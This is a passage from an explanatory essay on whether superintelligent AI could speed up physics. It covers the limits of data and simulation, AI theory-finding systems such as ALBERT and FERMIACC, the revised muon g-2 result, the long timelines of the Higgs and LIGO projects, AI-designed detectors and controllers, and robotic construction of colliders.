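| 10^-30 | 10^60 |

Even this is optimistic, because physicists would also need to predict, to 30 digits, what the rate would be without quantum gravity. Their predictions for LHC collisions are often uncertain by 1% or more.

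A cleverer analysis could help if quantum gravity caused an event that is otherwise impossible. There would be no background noise, so a single example might be enough to detect the effect. But if the event happened in a fraction ε ≈ 10^-30 of collisions, physicists would still need about 10^30 collisions to expect to see it once.

Physicists can observe very large numbers of particles in other ways. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan monitors a tank of water containing about 10^34 protons. Some theories that unify the Standard Model's forces at around 10^15 GeV predict that a few of these protons decay each year. Physicists have never seen one decay, which has ruled out the simplest of these theories. A small effect becomes testable when it has enough chances to occur or, as with light from distant gamma-ray bursts, a long enough distance to build up. A superintelligence might think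 of more such cases, which would be much more useful than a better analysis of ordinary collisions.

### Why simulated data add no evidence

A superintelligence could not make up for a shortage of measurements by simulating more, even though AI companies often train models on data that other models have generated. A simulation contains only what its designers put into it and what follows from that.

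Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. This is weak evidence that the coin is unfair, since 60 is only two standard deviations from the expected 50. A program then learns from these tosses and generates a million more, about 60% of them heads. An analyst who took them for real tosses would find the number of heads 200 standard deviations above what a fair coin would give and be certain that the coin was unfair, even though the only evidence is still the original 100 tosses.

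Simulated data also help physicists get more out of real collisions. They use simulations to work out what each theory predicts and to train programs to recognise particles. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) explain in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that a thorough analysis at a collider may need one to ten billion simulated collisions. But if the simulation leaves out some of the physics or describes the detector wrongly, it can lead physicists to false discoveries.

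AI programs have become superhuman at Go by playing against themselves, apparently without data, but their programmers had given them the complete rules. Physicists are still trying to find the rules of fundamental physics.

### Could an AI repeat Einstein's discovery?

A historical test like the one Hassabis proposed is one way to find out how far an AI can get with limited data. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* describes a version in which the AI's knowledge would stop at 1911, four years before Einstein completed general relativity.

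Several groups have since trained language models on old texts. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on texts from before 1900. Hla described observations to it that had puzzled physicists, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which had helped lead to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of photons. But most of the time it produced sentences that sounded like old physics and did not explain the observations.

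We can infer little from this about what a superintelligence could do. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, one version of the model has 3.29 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Leading models are thought to have far more. There is also much less text from before 1900 to learn from. On the other hand, the test was easier than Einstein's task, because Hla had picked out the observations that mattered and supplied one of the key ideas.

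It is also hard to keep later knowledge out of the training data. *Introducing talkie* describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English texts from before 1931. 张 reports that Nick Levine, one of its developers, and his colleagues found that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Some old documents have the wrong date, and others pick up modern text when people digitise them. Even Hla's standard model was trained on some material from after 1900, so there is a separate version without it.

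*The Einstein Test*, an opinion article, proposes a stricter procedure. Developers would first submit their AI's design and training plan. A committee of experts would then choose a historical breakthrough and prepare a dataset of everything people knew before it. The developers could not build in hints because they would not know which breakthrough the committee would choose.

Some researchers expect language models to fail such a test however much data they have. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Einstein had too few observations to find general relativity by looking for patterns in them, so he had to guess new principles. Zahavy thinks language models have no mechanism for this, although they could probably derive the consequences of principles they were given. The paper supports this with a historical case, not an experiment on current models. If Zahavy is right about Einstein,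 a reasoner who can make such guesses needs surprisingly little data, which is close to Yudkowsky's view.

### Plenty of data but the wrong law

An AI can also fail to find a law when it has more than enough data. In 2025 Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. It learned to predict where the planets would go next. To test whether it had also learned the law, the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet, then looked for a formula that matched its predictions. They found a different formula for each planetary system, and all of them were wrong.

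The model was given the positions of planets but no physics, and it was rewarded only for good predictions. Other methods do better at finding laws. Shalyt and colleagues mention AI Feynman, a program that looks for simple formulas and has recovered equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks. The orbit experiment therefore shows a weakness in one way of training AI, not that data like these are insufficient, since Newton found his law with far less.

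### Two AI systems for particle data

ALBERT is an AI system that proposes theories of particle physics. *Autonomous Discovery of Particle Physics Theories from Experimental Data* (Alexander, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ALBERT could discover three particles that physicists had not observed by 1990: the top quark, the tau neutrino and the Higgs boson.

ALBERT writes theories in a formal language of about 200 symbols, with a grammar that allows only well-formed quantum field theories. Alexander and colleagues first trained a small model on 100,000 random theories in this language and no physics papers. They then rewarded it for theories that were mathematically consistent, had no charged particles light enough for earlier experiments to have found, used few extra particles, and gave the right mass for the W boson. Heavy particles can affect the W boson's mass even when a collider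 doesn't have enough energy to make them.

After 320 attempts, ALBERT found six different theories that passed, and all of them contained a particle like the top quark. This took less than an hour on one chip.

| Particle | ALBERT's mass (GeV) | Measured mass (GeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Top quark | 178.9 ± 5.0 | 172.5 ± 0.3 |
| Higgs boson | 146.9 ± 17.4 | 125.2 ± 0.1 |

Most of the information behind this result came from sources other than the single measurement. Alexander and colleagues gave ALBERT the Standard Model's forces and the charges and masses of the particles already known. They say that the consistency rules, not the W boson's mass, determined what kind of particle was missing. Physicists had used similar reasoning to predict the top quark long before they found it in 1995.

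The estimates of the top quark and Higgs boson masses are also less impressive than they look. The W boson's mass alone cannot determine both, because a heavier top quark raises it and a heavier Higgs boson lowers it, so many pairs of masses fit. The uncertainties in the table are the spread between 100 repeated searches, and they depend partly on which masses the searches included.

ALBERT shows that an AI can quickly fill a gap in a framework physicists already have. Alexander and colleagues hope to use it to find the next heavy particle, but they would want about 100 precise measurements, which they expect to come from a collider that is still only proposed.

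Agrawal and colleagues built FERMIACC, a set of agents for particle theory. One agent reads a published paper on an experiment and proposes new particles to explain anything unusual in the data. Another criticises the proposal, and a third repairs it. The system then simulates the collisions that the theory predicts and compares them with the published results.

In tests on several LHC papers, FERMIACC produced new theories that could account for small excesses in the data. The most famous such excess was of pairs of photons with a combined energy of about 750 GeV, which ATLAS and CMS reported in December 2015. Physicists wrote hundreds of papers to explain it, but it disappeared in August 2016 with more data.

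FERMIACC had therefore found good explanations for what was almost certainly a chance fluctuation, as many physicists had before it. Agrawal and colleagues describe the excesses as mild fluctuations and do not claim a discovery. The agents also had a lot to work with, including the standard simulation software and commercial language models trained on modern physics. The simulation software limits what FERMIACC can test, which does not yet include theories with new force-carrying particles. Such a system could save theorists months of work, but physicists needed the 2016 data to learn that there was nothing to explain.

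### What could be hiding in the archives?

Old data sometimes contain discoveries that nobody noticed. In 2007 Duncan Lorimer and colleagues found a very short, powerful burst of radio waves in 2001 recordings from an Australian telescope. It was the first known fast radio burst, and astronomers have since found thousands.

Better analysis can also get useful results from data that once looked poor. In *The Knowledge Machine*, Strevens uses the 1919 eclipse as an example of scientists having to judge whether to trust an instrument. Einstein's theory predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian value. Photographs from one telescope in Brazil gave about 0.9, close to the Newtonian value, but the astronomers discounted them because the telescope had lost focus. In 1979 other astronomers measured the same photographs with a modern machine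 and got about 1.55, with an uncertainty of 0.34, which agrees with Einstein's prediction.

AI agents could do this kind of work on a much larger scale. Alexander and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Eric Moreno and colleagues in which agents carried out complete analyses of collider data, from selecting collisions to the final statistics. Physicists usually look for signs of theories they already find interesting, but agents could look for signs of thousands of others and combine data from experiments that different groups have always analysed separately.

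With so many searches, some would find striking results by chance. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only when chance alone would produce a signal at least as strong less than once in 3.5 million tries. If agents made 35 million independent searches by this standard, they should expect about ten false discoveries. They could reduce the problem by searching half of the data and checking the results on the other half, though this would make weak signals harder to detect. The physicists in Yudkowsky's story use a similar check when they show students part of a picture and ask them to predict the rest.

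The archives also leave out most collisions. Bunches of protons cross inside the LHC's main detectors up to 40 million times a second, but the detectors can keep full records of only a few thousand of these crossings. Electronics and software select which to keep within a fraction of a second. As Grosso and colleagues point out, later analysis cannot recover unrecorded information. If this system did not select the signals of a new particle, the particle may have appeared many times without leaving a record.

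### The muon's magnetism

The muon provides the best recent evidence that physicists can learn more from a measurement by improving their calculations. A muon acts like a tiny magnet. Quantum effects make this magnet stronger than the simplest theory predicts, by a fraction of about 0.00116592. Every kind of particle contributes to this number, including any that physicists have not discovered, so a mismatch between the measured and predicted values could reveal a new particle.

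For years, the muon's magnetic moment seemed to be larger than the Standard Model predicted. In 2021, experimenters at Fermilab confirmed an earlier measurement of the higher value, and many physicists hoped this was the first sign of new particles.

The hardest part of the prediction is the effect of quarks, which briefly appear and disappear around the muon. In 2020 an international group of theorists, the Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, estimated it from measurements of how often electrons and their antiparticles turn into particles made of quarks. Other theorists calculated it on a grid, directly from the theory of the strong force. As these calculations improved, they gave a larger effect, and in May 2025 the Theory Initiative adopted them. A week later the Fermilab team published its final result.

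| | Value (in units of 10^-11) | Gap between prediction and the 2025 measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 prediction | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 262, or 5.8 standard deviations |
| 2025 prediction | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 39, or 0.6 standard deviations |
| 2025 measurement (world average) | 116,592,072 ± 15 | |

The measured value of the muon's magnetic moment had hardly changed since 2021. A better calculation of the Standard Model's prediction brought it into agreement with the measurement, removing what had looked like one of the strongest signs of new physics.

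Physicists could learn more from the same muon measurement, because the prediction is now about four times as uncertain as the experiment. If a superintelligence made the prediction as precise as the measurement, physicists could compare the two about three times as accurately. They might then find a real mismatch without measuring the muon again.

Calculation has not explained everything, though. The 2020 prediction relied on several experiments with electrons and their antiparticles, and in 2023 a newer experiment in Russia got a clearly higher result that fits the muon measurement better. Nobody knows why the experiments disagree. AI agents might find the cause in the surviving data if it is a mistake in the analysis, but physicists may have to repeat the measurement if it was a fault in a detector that has since shut down.

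## How long do physics experiments take, and could AI shorten them?

The largest experiments in fundamental physics take decades. Physicists found the Higgs boson 48 years after theorists proposed it, and first detected gravitational waves 99 years after Einstein predicted them. Analysing the decisive data took only weeks or months. The rest of the time went on working out what to look for, designing the machines, raising money, building them and waiting for a signal. AI can already help design and run experiments, so it could shorten several of these stages. But some measurements need a minimum amount of time or equipment, however clever the experimenter is.

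### How often do new instruments lead to discoveries?

These delays matter most if discoveries usually come from new instruments. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought they do. In his 1997 book *Imagined Worlds*, he distinguished concept-driven revolutions, which explain old facts in a new way, from tool-driven revolutions, which turn up new facts that someone then has to explain. Einstein's theory of gravity is an example of the first kind, and Galileo's use of the telescope is an example of the second. Dyson counted seven concept-driven revolutions in the previous 500 years (those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein, plus quantum mechanics) and about twenty tool-driven ones.

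This was a rough estimate, and another historian might divide up the same events differently. The balance may also differ in physics, since five of Dyson's seven concept-driven revolutions took place in physics or astronomy. Altman and Hassabis hope to get this kind of advance from AI.

Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the London School of Economics, made a more systematic count in *Predictable serendipity* (2026), which covers more than 750 major discoveries from all the sciences, including every one that won a Nobel Prize. Scientists reported a moment of luck in about one in six. Krauss found that these discoveries usually came soon after someone first used a powerful new tool. For example, a discharge tube, which passes electricity through thin gas, led to the discovery of X-rays. Other researchers with the same tool could have made the same discovery. *New scientific fields are triggered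 by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) also traces the origins of more than 350 scientific fields to new methods and tools.

Krauss's collection contains only successes, so we can't use it to estimate how often a new instrument reveals nothing unexpected, as has happened so far at the LHC. Krauss also counts both methods and apparatus. A superintelligence might invent a new statistical method just by thinking, so a count that combines such methods with telescopes doesn't show how much equipment it would have to build.

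Tools and ideas are also hard to separate. In 1936 Carl Anderson and Seth Neddermeyer found the muon in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the tracks of particles visible, although theorists had not predicted it. In 1983 physicists at CERN found the W boson close to the mass that theorists had predicted. Both discoveries needed apparatus, whether or not the idea came first.

If instruments matter this much, AI could help by designing them. Nature's *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (2026) argues that this might be AI's most important contribution to science.

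### The Higgs boson, 1964 to 2012

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the prediction to the first serious plans for the LHC | 1964 to 1984 | 20 years |
| Design and negotiation, until approval | 1984 to December 1994 | 11 years |
| Construction, until the first beams | December 1994 to September 2008 | 14 years |
| Repairs after an accident, until the first collisions | September 2008 to November 2009 | 14 months |
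| Collisions, until the announcement | November 2009 to July 2012 | 2 years 8 months |

The final analysis was remarkably quick. The experimenters used data recorded until the middle of June 2012 and announced the discovery on 4 July.

A superintelligence could have saved some of the first twenty years. For example, it took theorists until 1971 to show that the theory containing the Higgs boson gives finite answers. But they also needed evidence that the theory described nature, which came from experiments in 1973 and 1983. The theory also did not predict the mass of the Higgs boson. In 1976 John Ellis, Mary K. Gaillard and Dimitri Nanopoulos worked out how experimenters might recognise the particle, but advised against large searches because they did not know what mass to look for.

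Approval of the LHC and the Superconducting Super Collider depended on money and politics. *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (Canelli, 2026) compares the two. The Super Collider was an 83-kilometre ring in Texas, designed for about three times the LHC's energy. The US Congress cancelled it in 1993, after construction had begun. CERN's member states also had doubts about the LHC's cost, but approved it 14 months later. To help pay for it, CERN cut about 800 permanent jobs, and the United States contributed around half a billion dollars. Canelli thinks the Texas machine would probably have found the Higgs boson years earlier. Better physics would not have saved it, because Congress did not cancel it over the physics.

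Construction of the Large Hadron Collider took 14 years, even though CERN had already dug the tunnel in the 1980s for an earlier collider. In 1996 CERN planned to finish in 2005. Nine days after the first beams in 2008, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets caused a helium leak that damaged dozens of other magnets. A more careful inspection might have found the fault, so greater intelligence could probably have saved most of a year.

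### Gravitational waves, 1916 to 2015

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the prediction to a detailed study of a laser detector | 1916 to 1972 | 56 years |
| Prototypes and proposals, until approval of LIGO | 1972 to 1990 | 18 years |
| Funding and choice of sites, until construction | 1990 to 1994 | 4 years |
| Construction and testing, until the first search | 1994 to 2002 | 8 years |
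| Searches that found nothing | 2002 to 2010 | 8 years |
| Rebuilding, until the first detection | 2010 to September 2015 | 5 years |

LIGO's physicists then spent five months checking the signal before they announced it in February 2016.

Thinking could have saved more time in the search for gravitational waves than in the search for the Higgs boson. Until the late 1950s, physicists disagreed about whether gravitational waves carry energy. Richard Feynman helped to settle the question in 1957 with a thought experiment. A passing wave moves two beads back and forth along a rough stick, and the friction heats the stick, so the wave must carry energy. Someone could have thought of this in 1916. But to detect the waves, a superintelligence of that time would still have had to invent the laser, first built in 1960, and learn to make extremely good mirrors.

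The eight years of searches were unsuccessful because the detectors weren't sensitive enough, not because the analysis was slow. A gravitational wave gets weaker in proportion to the distance it has travelled. The rebuilt detectors were about three times as sensitive, so they could detect the same kind of event about three times as far away, which meant they covered about 27 times the volume of space. They recorded their first wave four days before the official start of observations.

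### The next two colliders

Even upgrading an existing collider, the LHC, is expected to take about 14 years from approval to operation. CERN approved the project in 2016 and switched off the LHC on 29 June 2026 so that workers could replace 1.2 kilometres of the accelerator. The upgraded machine, the High-Luminosity LHC, should start in 2030. Its luminosity, which determines how often particles collide, will be up to ten times what the LHC's designers originally planned.

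CERN's proposed successor is the Future Circular Collider, a 91-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border. On 22 May 2026 the CERN Council, which represents the member states, unanimously adopted a strategy that calls for it. Canelli stresses that the project needs more money than CERN's current budget provides. *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026) describes the science as settled but not the funding. The funding was still unsettled in late October, when WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) put the cost at about 16 billion euros and forecast difficult negotiations.

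CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider would first collide electrons with their antiparticles. Later it could collide protons at more than twice the energy planned for the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas. Under the schedule in CERN's 2025 feasibility study, the electron collisions would begin in the 2040s and the proton collisions in the 2070s, by which time someone who started a doctorate in 2026 might have retired.

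### Why some measurements take so long

Once a machine is running, the simplest limit is random variation. The random error in a count of N events is about √N, or 1/√N as a fraction of the count, so physicists need 10,000 events for an accuracy of 1% and a million for 0.1%. If R is the number of these events that happen each year and the detector and software pick out a fraction f of them, the time needed to reach a fractional error σ is

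t = 1 / (R f σ²)

AI can increase f, but not above 1, so an experiment that already picks out half of the events could at best finish in half the time. AI may save more time if it can also remove other events that look similar. Beyond that, physicists need to increase R, which usually requires a better machine.

A better machine can collect data much faster. Between 1989 and 1995, an earlier collider at CERN gave physicists about 17 million Z bosons, which, like W bosons, carry the weak force. The Future Circular Collider should produce about six trillion in four years, which would have taken about two million years at the old collider's rate. The larger sample would reduce the random error by a factor of about 600.

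Rare events are harder still, because physicists may wait years to see one. Some detectors look for dark matter by watching a tank of liquid xenon for the tiny recoil when a particle hits a nucleus. Grosso and colleagues say that such recoils may happen less than once a year in each tonne. If they happen r times a year per tonne, a detector of M tonnes has a probability of

e^(−rMt)

of seeing none in t years. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, physicists need rMt to be about 3. If r is 0.1, a five-tonne detector would take six years and a fifty-tonne detector about seven months. More material can thus replace time, but the world produces only something like 60 tonnes of xenon a year. Neutrinos from the Sun cause similar recoils, so a bigger tank also collects more false signals.

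Astronomers can't speed up the events they observe. A star in our galaxy explodes as a supernova perhaps twice a century, and the last supernova close enough for detectors to catch its neutrinos was in 1987. A superintelligence could prepare better instruments for the next one but could not make it happen sooner.

There is also only one observable universe. Cosmologists test theories of its beginning with faint radiation left over from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. The theories predict how strongly the temperature of this radiation should vary, on average, over different angles on the sky. Cosmologists label the angles by a number ℓ, which is roughly 180 degrees divided by the angle. For each ℓ the sky provides only 2ℓ + 1 independent numbers to average, so even a perfect measurement leaves a fractional uncertainty of

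√(2 / (2ℓ + 1))

We can observe only one sky, which limits how precisely we can measure the power of temperature patterns in the cosmic microwave background. The minimum uncertainty is 63% for patterns about 90 degrees across (ℓ = 2) and 3% for patterns about a third as wide as the Moon (ℓ = 1,000). The Planck spacecraft, which mapped the radiation from 2009 to 2013, essentially reached this limit for patterns larger than about a tenth of a degree. No future telescope can do much better on the largest patterns, but cosmologists can still learn more from other measurements, such as three-dimensional maps of galaxies, which contain many more independent patterns.

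More data do not help once systematic error dominates. This is error that affects every measurement in the same way, such as a badly calibrated detector. If the random error is σ and the systematic error is s, the total is

√(σ² + s²)

In an example from Grosso and colleagues, the systematic error is 5%, so reducing the random error from 1% to 0.1% lowers the total error only from 5.1% to 5.0%. They say no algorithm can remove the remaining uncertainty. This is true for a given detector and its recorded data, but physicists can often reduce the systematic error with a better calibration or a better design, and both depend on ideas.

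### Detectors designed by AI

AI has made its most impressive progress in designing experiments. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) reports 50 designs for gravitational-wave detectors that outperform the best human designs in simulation.

A detector like LIGO splits laser light, sends it along two long arms and recombines it to reveal tiny changes in the arms' length. There are more than 100 million ways to arrange ten mirrors and other optical parts in such a detector. Krenn and colleagues made searching them manageable by using a general template, a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with between 187 and 463 adjustable numbers. Setting a mirror to let all light through effectively removes it, so the program can change the whole layout by adjusting numbers gradually.

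The program Urania starts with thousands of mostly random detector settings and improves 1,000 of them at a time. A simulator calculates how sensitive each detector would be, with penalties for impractical features such as too much laser power on a mirror. Urania keeps the improvements and removes parts that make no difference. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, or about six days on 10,000 processors.

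Krenn and colleagues compared the designs with Voyager, a proposed upgrade of LIGO, after tuning more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each type of observation. The best design for observing what happens after two neutron stars merge was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. Since the number of detectable events grows with the cube of sensitivity, it might detect about 69 times as many of these events. For supernovae, sensitivity improved by an average factor of 1.6, and the expected number of detections was 3.8 times as high.

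Nobody has built any of these detectors. A simulator includes only the sources of noise that its programmers know about, and real detectors have others. LIGO's detector in Louisiana, for example, could hardly operate during the day at first because of logging in the nearby forest, until engineers installed better protection from vibration in 2004. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* reports that a few of the designs could be used to upgrade existing detectors if tests succeed.

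The likely gain for LIGO itself is smaller. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari, one of Urania's developers, describes a design that adds a three-kilometre ring in which light circulates before it reaches the detector. His team took months to understand the design, which seems to use a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimates that it would have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive from the start. That would mean 33 to 52% more detections, so a three-year search would have taken between two and two and a quarter years. This would be very useful, but the time saved is small compared with the twenty years of construction and upgrades.

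Other groups are making detector design faster. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) trains a neural network to imitate the slow simulator. In *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026), Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues use AI to choose the length and direction of a detector's arms as well as its internal settings. So far they have done this only for fictional detectors at two example sites.

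Some smaller AI-designed experiments have been built. Krenn's team used a program called PyTheus to look for a new way to entangle two particles that have never met. Anton Zeilinger and colleagues had proposed a method in 1993, but the program found a simpler one that used an idea from a different part of optics. Krenn at first thought it must be wrong. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma in Nanjing reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked. According to Scientific American, other laboratories had already carried out experiments designed by MELVIN, an earlier program of Krenn's. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* describes a newer method, in which a language model writes code that generates a whole family of experiments so that physicists can understand the general idea.

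AI has a proven ability to design tabletop experiments. Physicists understand the parts of these experiments very well and can assemble them from standard equipment. For a kilometre-scale detector, design is only one of several slow stages.

### AI at the controls

AI has also improved a large existing detector. LIGO's mirrors hang like pendulums, and the pressure of the laser light can twist them. A control system keeps pushing them back into place, but this adds noise that hides low-frequency gravitational waves. In September 2025, Jonas Buchli and colleagues at Google DeepMind, LIGO and the Gran Sasso Science Institute reported training an AI controller in simulation and then testing it on the LIGO detector in Louisiana. It reduced the control system's noise between 10 and 30 hertz by a factor of more than 30.

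Other sources of noise at these frequencies kept the detector as a whole from becoming 30 times as sensitive. Still, the test was done on the real machine and needed no new construction. The heaviest black holes merge at low frequencies, and merging neutron stars first become detectable there, so an improvement could reveal new kinds of event and give astronomers earlier warning. HotHardware's *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* describes similar work at Fermilab, where researchers use AI to tune equipment for Mu2e, an experiment that will look for muons turning directly into electrons.

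Language-model agents can now also run small experiments. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) gave an agent control of a spectrometer that uses defects in diamond to detect signals from hydrogen nuclei. The agent calibrated it from scratch and reached a precision of about 1 hertz. In another project, an agent determined the direction of each of 2,178 tiny magnets from images too blurred to show them separately. The group believes nobody had done this before.

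Reed and colleagues also explain why agents still need people. A mathematician's agent can check a proof by computer, but a laboratory agent has to judge whether an approximation is good enough, and it may take a measurement to find out. The agent may not know about a quirk of the apparatus, or may suggest a change that is impractical for the laboratory. The group therefore limits what it can do and has it ask permission before doing anything risky. They say their system saves time, but they have not yet measured how much.

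A superintelligence would presumably need less supervision. It could also try thousands of settings on an experiment that takes seconds to repeat, but it could make only twelve attempts a year on one that takes a month to produce each result.

### Can cleverer tests replace slow ones?

The website If Anyone Builds It accepts that even very intelligent minds would sometimes have to wait for results, but argues that they could get around many slow tests. One way is to find the answer in old data, which works only if the data contain it. The site lists five others, and physicists have already used versions of most of them.

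**One way to shorten an experiment is to find a faster test that is just as reliable.** General relativity predicts that light climbing a height h in the Earth's gravity loses a fraction gh/c² of its frequency, where g is the acceleration of a falling object. Physicists once expected to need clocks in space to measure this accurately. In 1958 Rudolf Mössbauer discovered a way to make gamma rays with a very precise frequency, and by 1960 Robert Pound and Glen Rebka had used it to measure the effect over 22.5 metres in a tower at Harvard, where the change was only about 2.5 parts in 10^15.

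Small experiments can sometimes replace colliders too. Unknown heavy particles could make the electron's charge very slightly lopsided. In 2023 physicists in Colorado looked for this in trapped molecules and found nothing. That ruled out some kinds of particles that are too heavy for the LHC to make. But if they had seen an effect, they would not have known which particle caused it.

Running many quick, less reliable tests at once reduces random error but not an error that all the tests share. A hundred detectors with the same fault would all be wrong in the same way. A superintelligence might do better with a hundred detectors of different designs, but they would cost more.

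**AI could run complicated tests together and untangle the results.** The LHC's detectors already do this. Each time two bunches of protons cross, about 60 pairs may collide at once, and software works out which particles came from which collision. The upgraded machine may have up to 200 collisions per crossing. Better software lets physicists use a higher collision rate, so intelligence does save running time here.

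AI might shorten experiments by building a device that does them faster. The site's examples are bacteria that could make many drugs at once or respond to radio instructions. These are speculative, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a collider. Automated laboratories are a more modest version of the idea.

An AI could skip the test by building something that works whichever theory is right. The site gives the example of early GPS satellites, which could keep time with or without Einstein's corrections. This is good engineering, but it doesn't help anyone learn which theory is right. The GPS engineers did compare the theories, by leaving the correction off for about 20 days after launching a test satellite in 1977. The clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, close to the 446.5 that general relativity had predicted.

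The site also cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and about $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers did most of the work in the last two years, after improving their methods and equipment. This is good evidence that clever people can remove bottlenecks. But the project consisted of reading billions of letters of DNA, which many machines could do at the same time, and each improvement helped immediately. A collider produces nothing until almost all of it is finished. The LHC, which opened three years late, is probably a better guide to large physics projects.

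### Could robots build the machines?

Kaplan's view that ten-year plans for colliders are pointless depends on AI transforming construction. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how this might happen. At first, AI would direct human workers, which they think could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with current physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, the robots and their factories could double in number about once a year. Much later, very small machines might double in number in days or weeks.

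If the robot workforce doubled every year, it would be about 1,000 times larger after ten years. Annual doubling is a forecast based on production costs and comparisons with existing industries and living things, and no robot factory has yet reproduced itself. A delay in the early doublings, perhaps from a shortage of some material, would delay all the later ones. But the forecast requires no new physics, so a future collider would not necessarily take the 14 years that the LHC took to build.

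Much of that construction could have happened in parallel. The LHC has 1,232 main bending magnets, each 15 metres long, and the manufacturers needed several years to make them. Ten times as many factories might have made them in months. If a tunnelling machine advances 15 metres a day, eight machines could dig the Future Circular Collider's 91 kilometres in about two years. Eighty machines could do it in about 11 weeks, although someone would first have to dig more shafts to get them underground.

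Other steps have to follow one another. Engineers can't install magnets until the tunnel has been dug, and cooling a section of the LHC to its operating temperature takes about six weeks. They then have to find the faults that appear only when the whole machine runs. With enough robots, a large collider might take a few years instead of fourteen, but this is a guess, since nobody has built one that way.

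Cheap construction would also make approval easier. If robots made the economy ten times larger and the collider cost the same, its share of government income would fall by 90%. Governments would still have to agree on whether to build it and where. They might also build several, which would shorten the experiment. Ten Future Circular Colliders could produce the planned six trillion Z bosons in about five months instead of four years, at close to ten times the cost.

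## Do the doubts apply to physics whose basic laws are known?

The doubts apply much less strongly where the basic laws are known. Most physicists already have the equations they need, so a superintelligence could help them without waiting for a new collider or a measurable quantum effect of gravity. Some calculations would still grow too large to carry out, and someone would still have to make the things whose properties it calculated and measure them.

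### How many physicists look for new laws?

Battiston, Musciotto and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Census of Physics*, used publication records to sort 135,877 physicists active between 1985 and 2015 into nine fields. They assigned each physicist to every field where that person published more than a typical physicist does. 63% belonged to at least two fields, so the fields' shares add up to more than 100%.

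| Field | Physicists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Condensed matter (solids and liquids) | 62,000 | 46% |
| General, including relativity and quantum mechanics | 34,000 | 25% |
| Particle physics | 33,000 | 24% |
| Interdisciplinary | 32,000 | 24% |
| Classical, including fluids and optics | 28,000 | 21% |
| Nuclear | 24,000 | 18% |
| Atoms and molecules | 20,000 | 15% |
| Astrophysics and geophysics | 19,000 | 14% |
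| Plasma | Under 11,000 | 8% |

Particle physics, general physics and astrophysics all include both the search for new laws and other work. Many particle physicists calculate what the Standard Model predicts, while some researchers in the other two fields look for new laws.

More recent figures also show considerably fewer physicists in particle physics than in condensed matter. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* lists 1,932 physics doctorates in the United States in 2024. Of these, 317 were in condensed matter and materials, 163 in particle physics and 73 in plasma physics, though 800 were in general or unspecified categories. It lists another 357 doctorates in materials sciences separately. The American Physical Society's membership figures, APS (2022), put 13.4% of members in the condensed matter division,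 6.9% in fluid dynamics, 6.7% in particles and fields, and 5.7% in plasma physics.

### Ideas, computing or measurement?

Computing power is the main limit in fluid dynamics. Physicists have had the Navier–Stokes equations since the nineteenth century, but a turbulent flow contains eddies of many sizes, and a full simulation has to track even the smallest. The number of grid points needed grows roughly as Re^(9/4), where Re, the Reynolds number, is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the flow. For an airliner, Re is around 10^8, so the simulation would need about 10^18 points. Storing the speed and pressure at every point would take thousands of times the memory of the largest supercomputers. Instead, engineers use approximate rules for the small eddies and check the results in wind tunnels. AI could look for better rules by testing them against full simulations of smaller flows.

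Plasma physicists, who study gases so hot that electrons have broken free of their atoms, have a similar problem with time. In the magnetic field of a large fusion machine, an electron circles once every seven trillionths of a second, while a long experiment lasts several minutes. Simulating every turn would take tens of trillions of steps per electron, so physicists average over the circling. They also depend on a few large machines for their data.

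Making and measuring materials is often the slow part of studying them. *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) describes condensed matter physicists who grow crystals milligram by milligram and then wait to get a few hours of time at a beamline, a measuring station at a large X-ray source. The measurements are also hard to combine, because each technique reveals something different about a material and laboratories record results differently.

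Condensed matter physicists sometimes lack ideas too. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, were discovered in 1911 but not explained until 1957. Physicists had known the relevant quantum equation since 1926, so a superintelligence might have saved much of the 31 years that followed. It might not have saved all of them, because an important clue came only in 1950. Experimenters found that samples of the same element become superconducting at a lower temperature when their atoms are heavier, which suggested that the atoms' vibrations were involved.

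### Why AI could help more here

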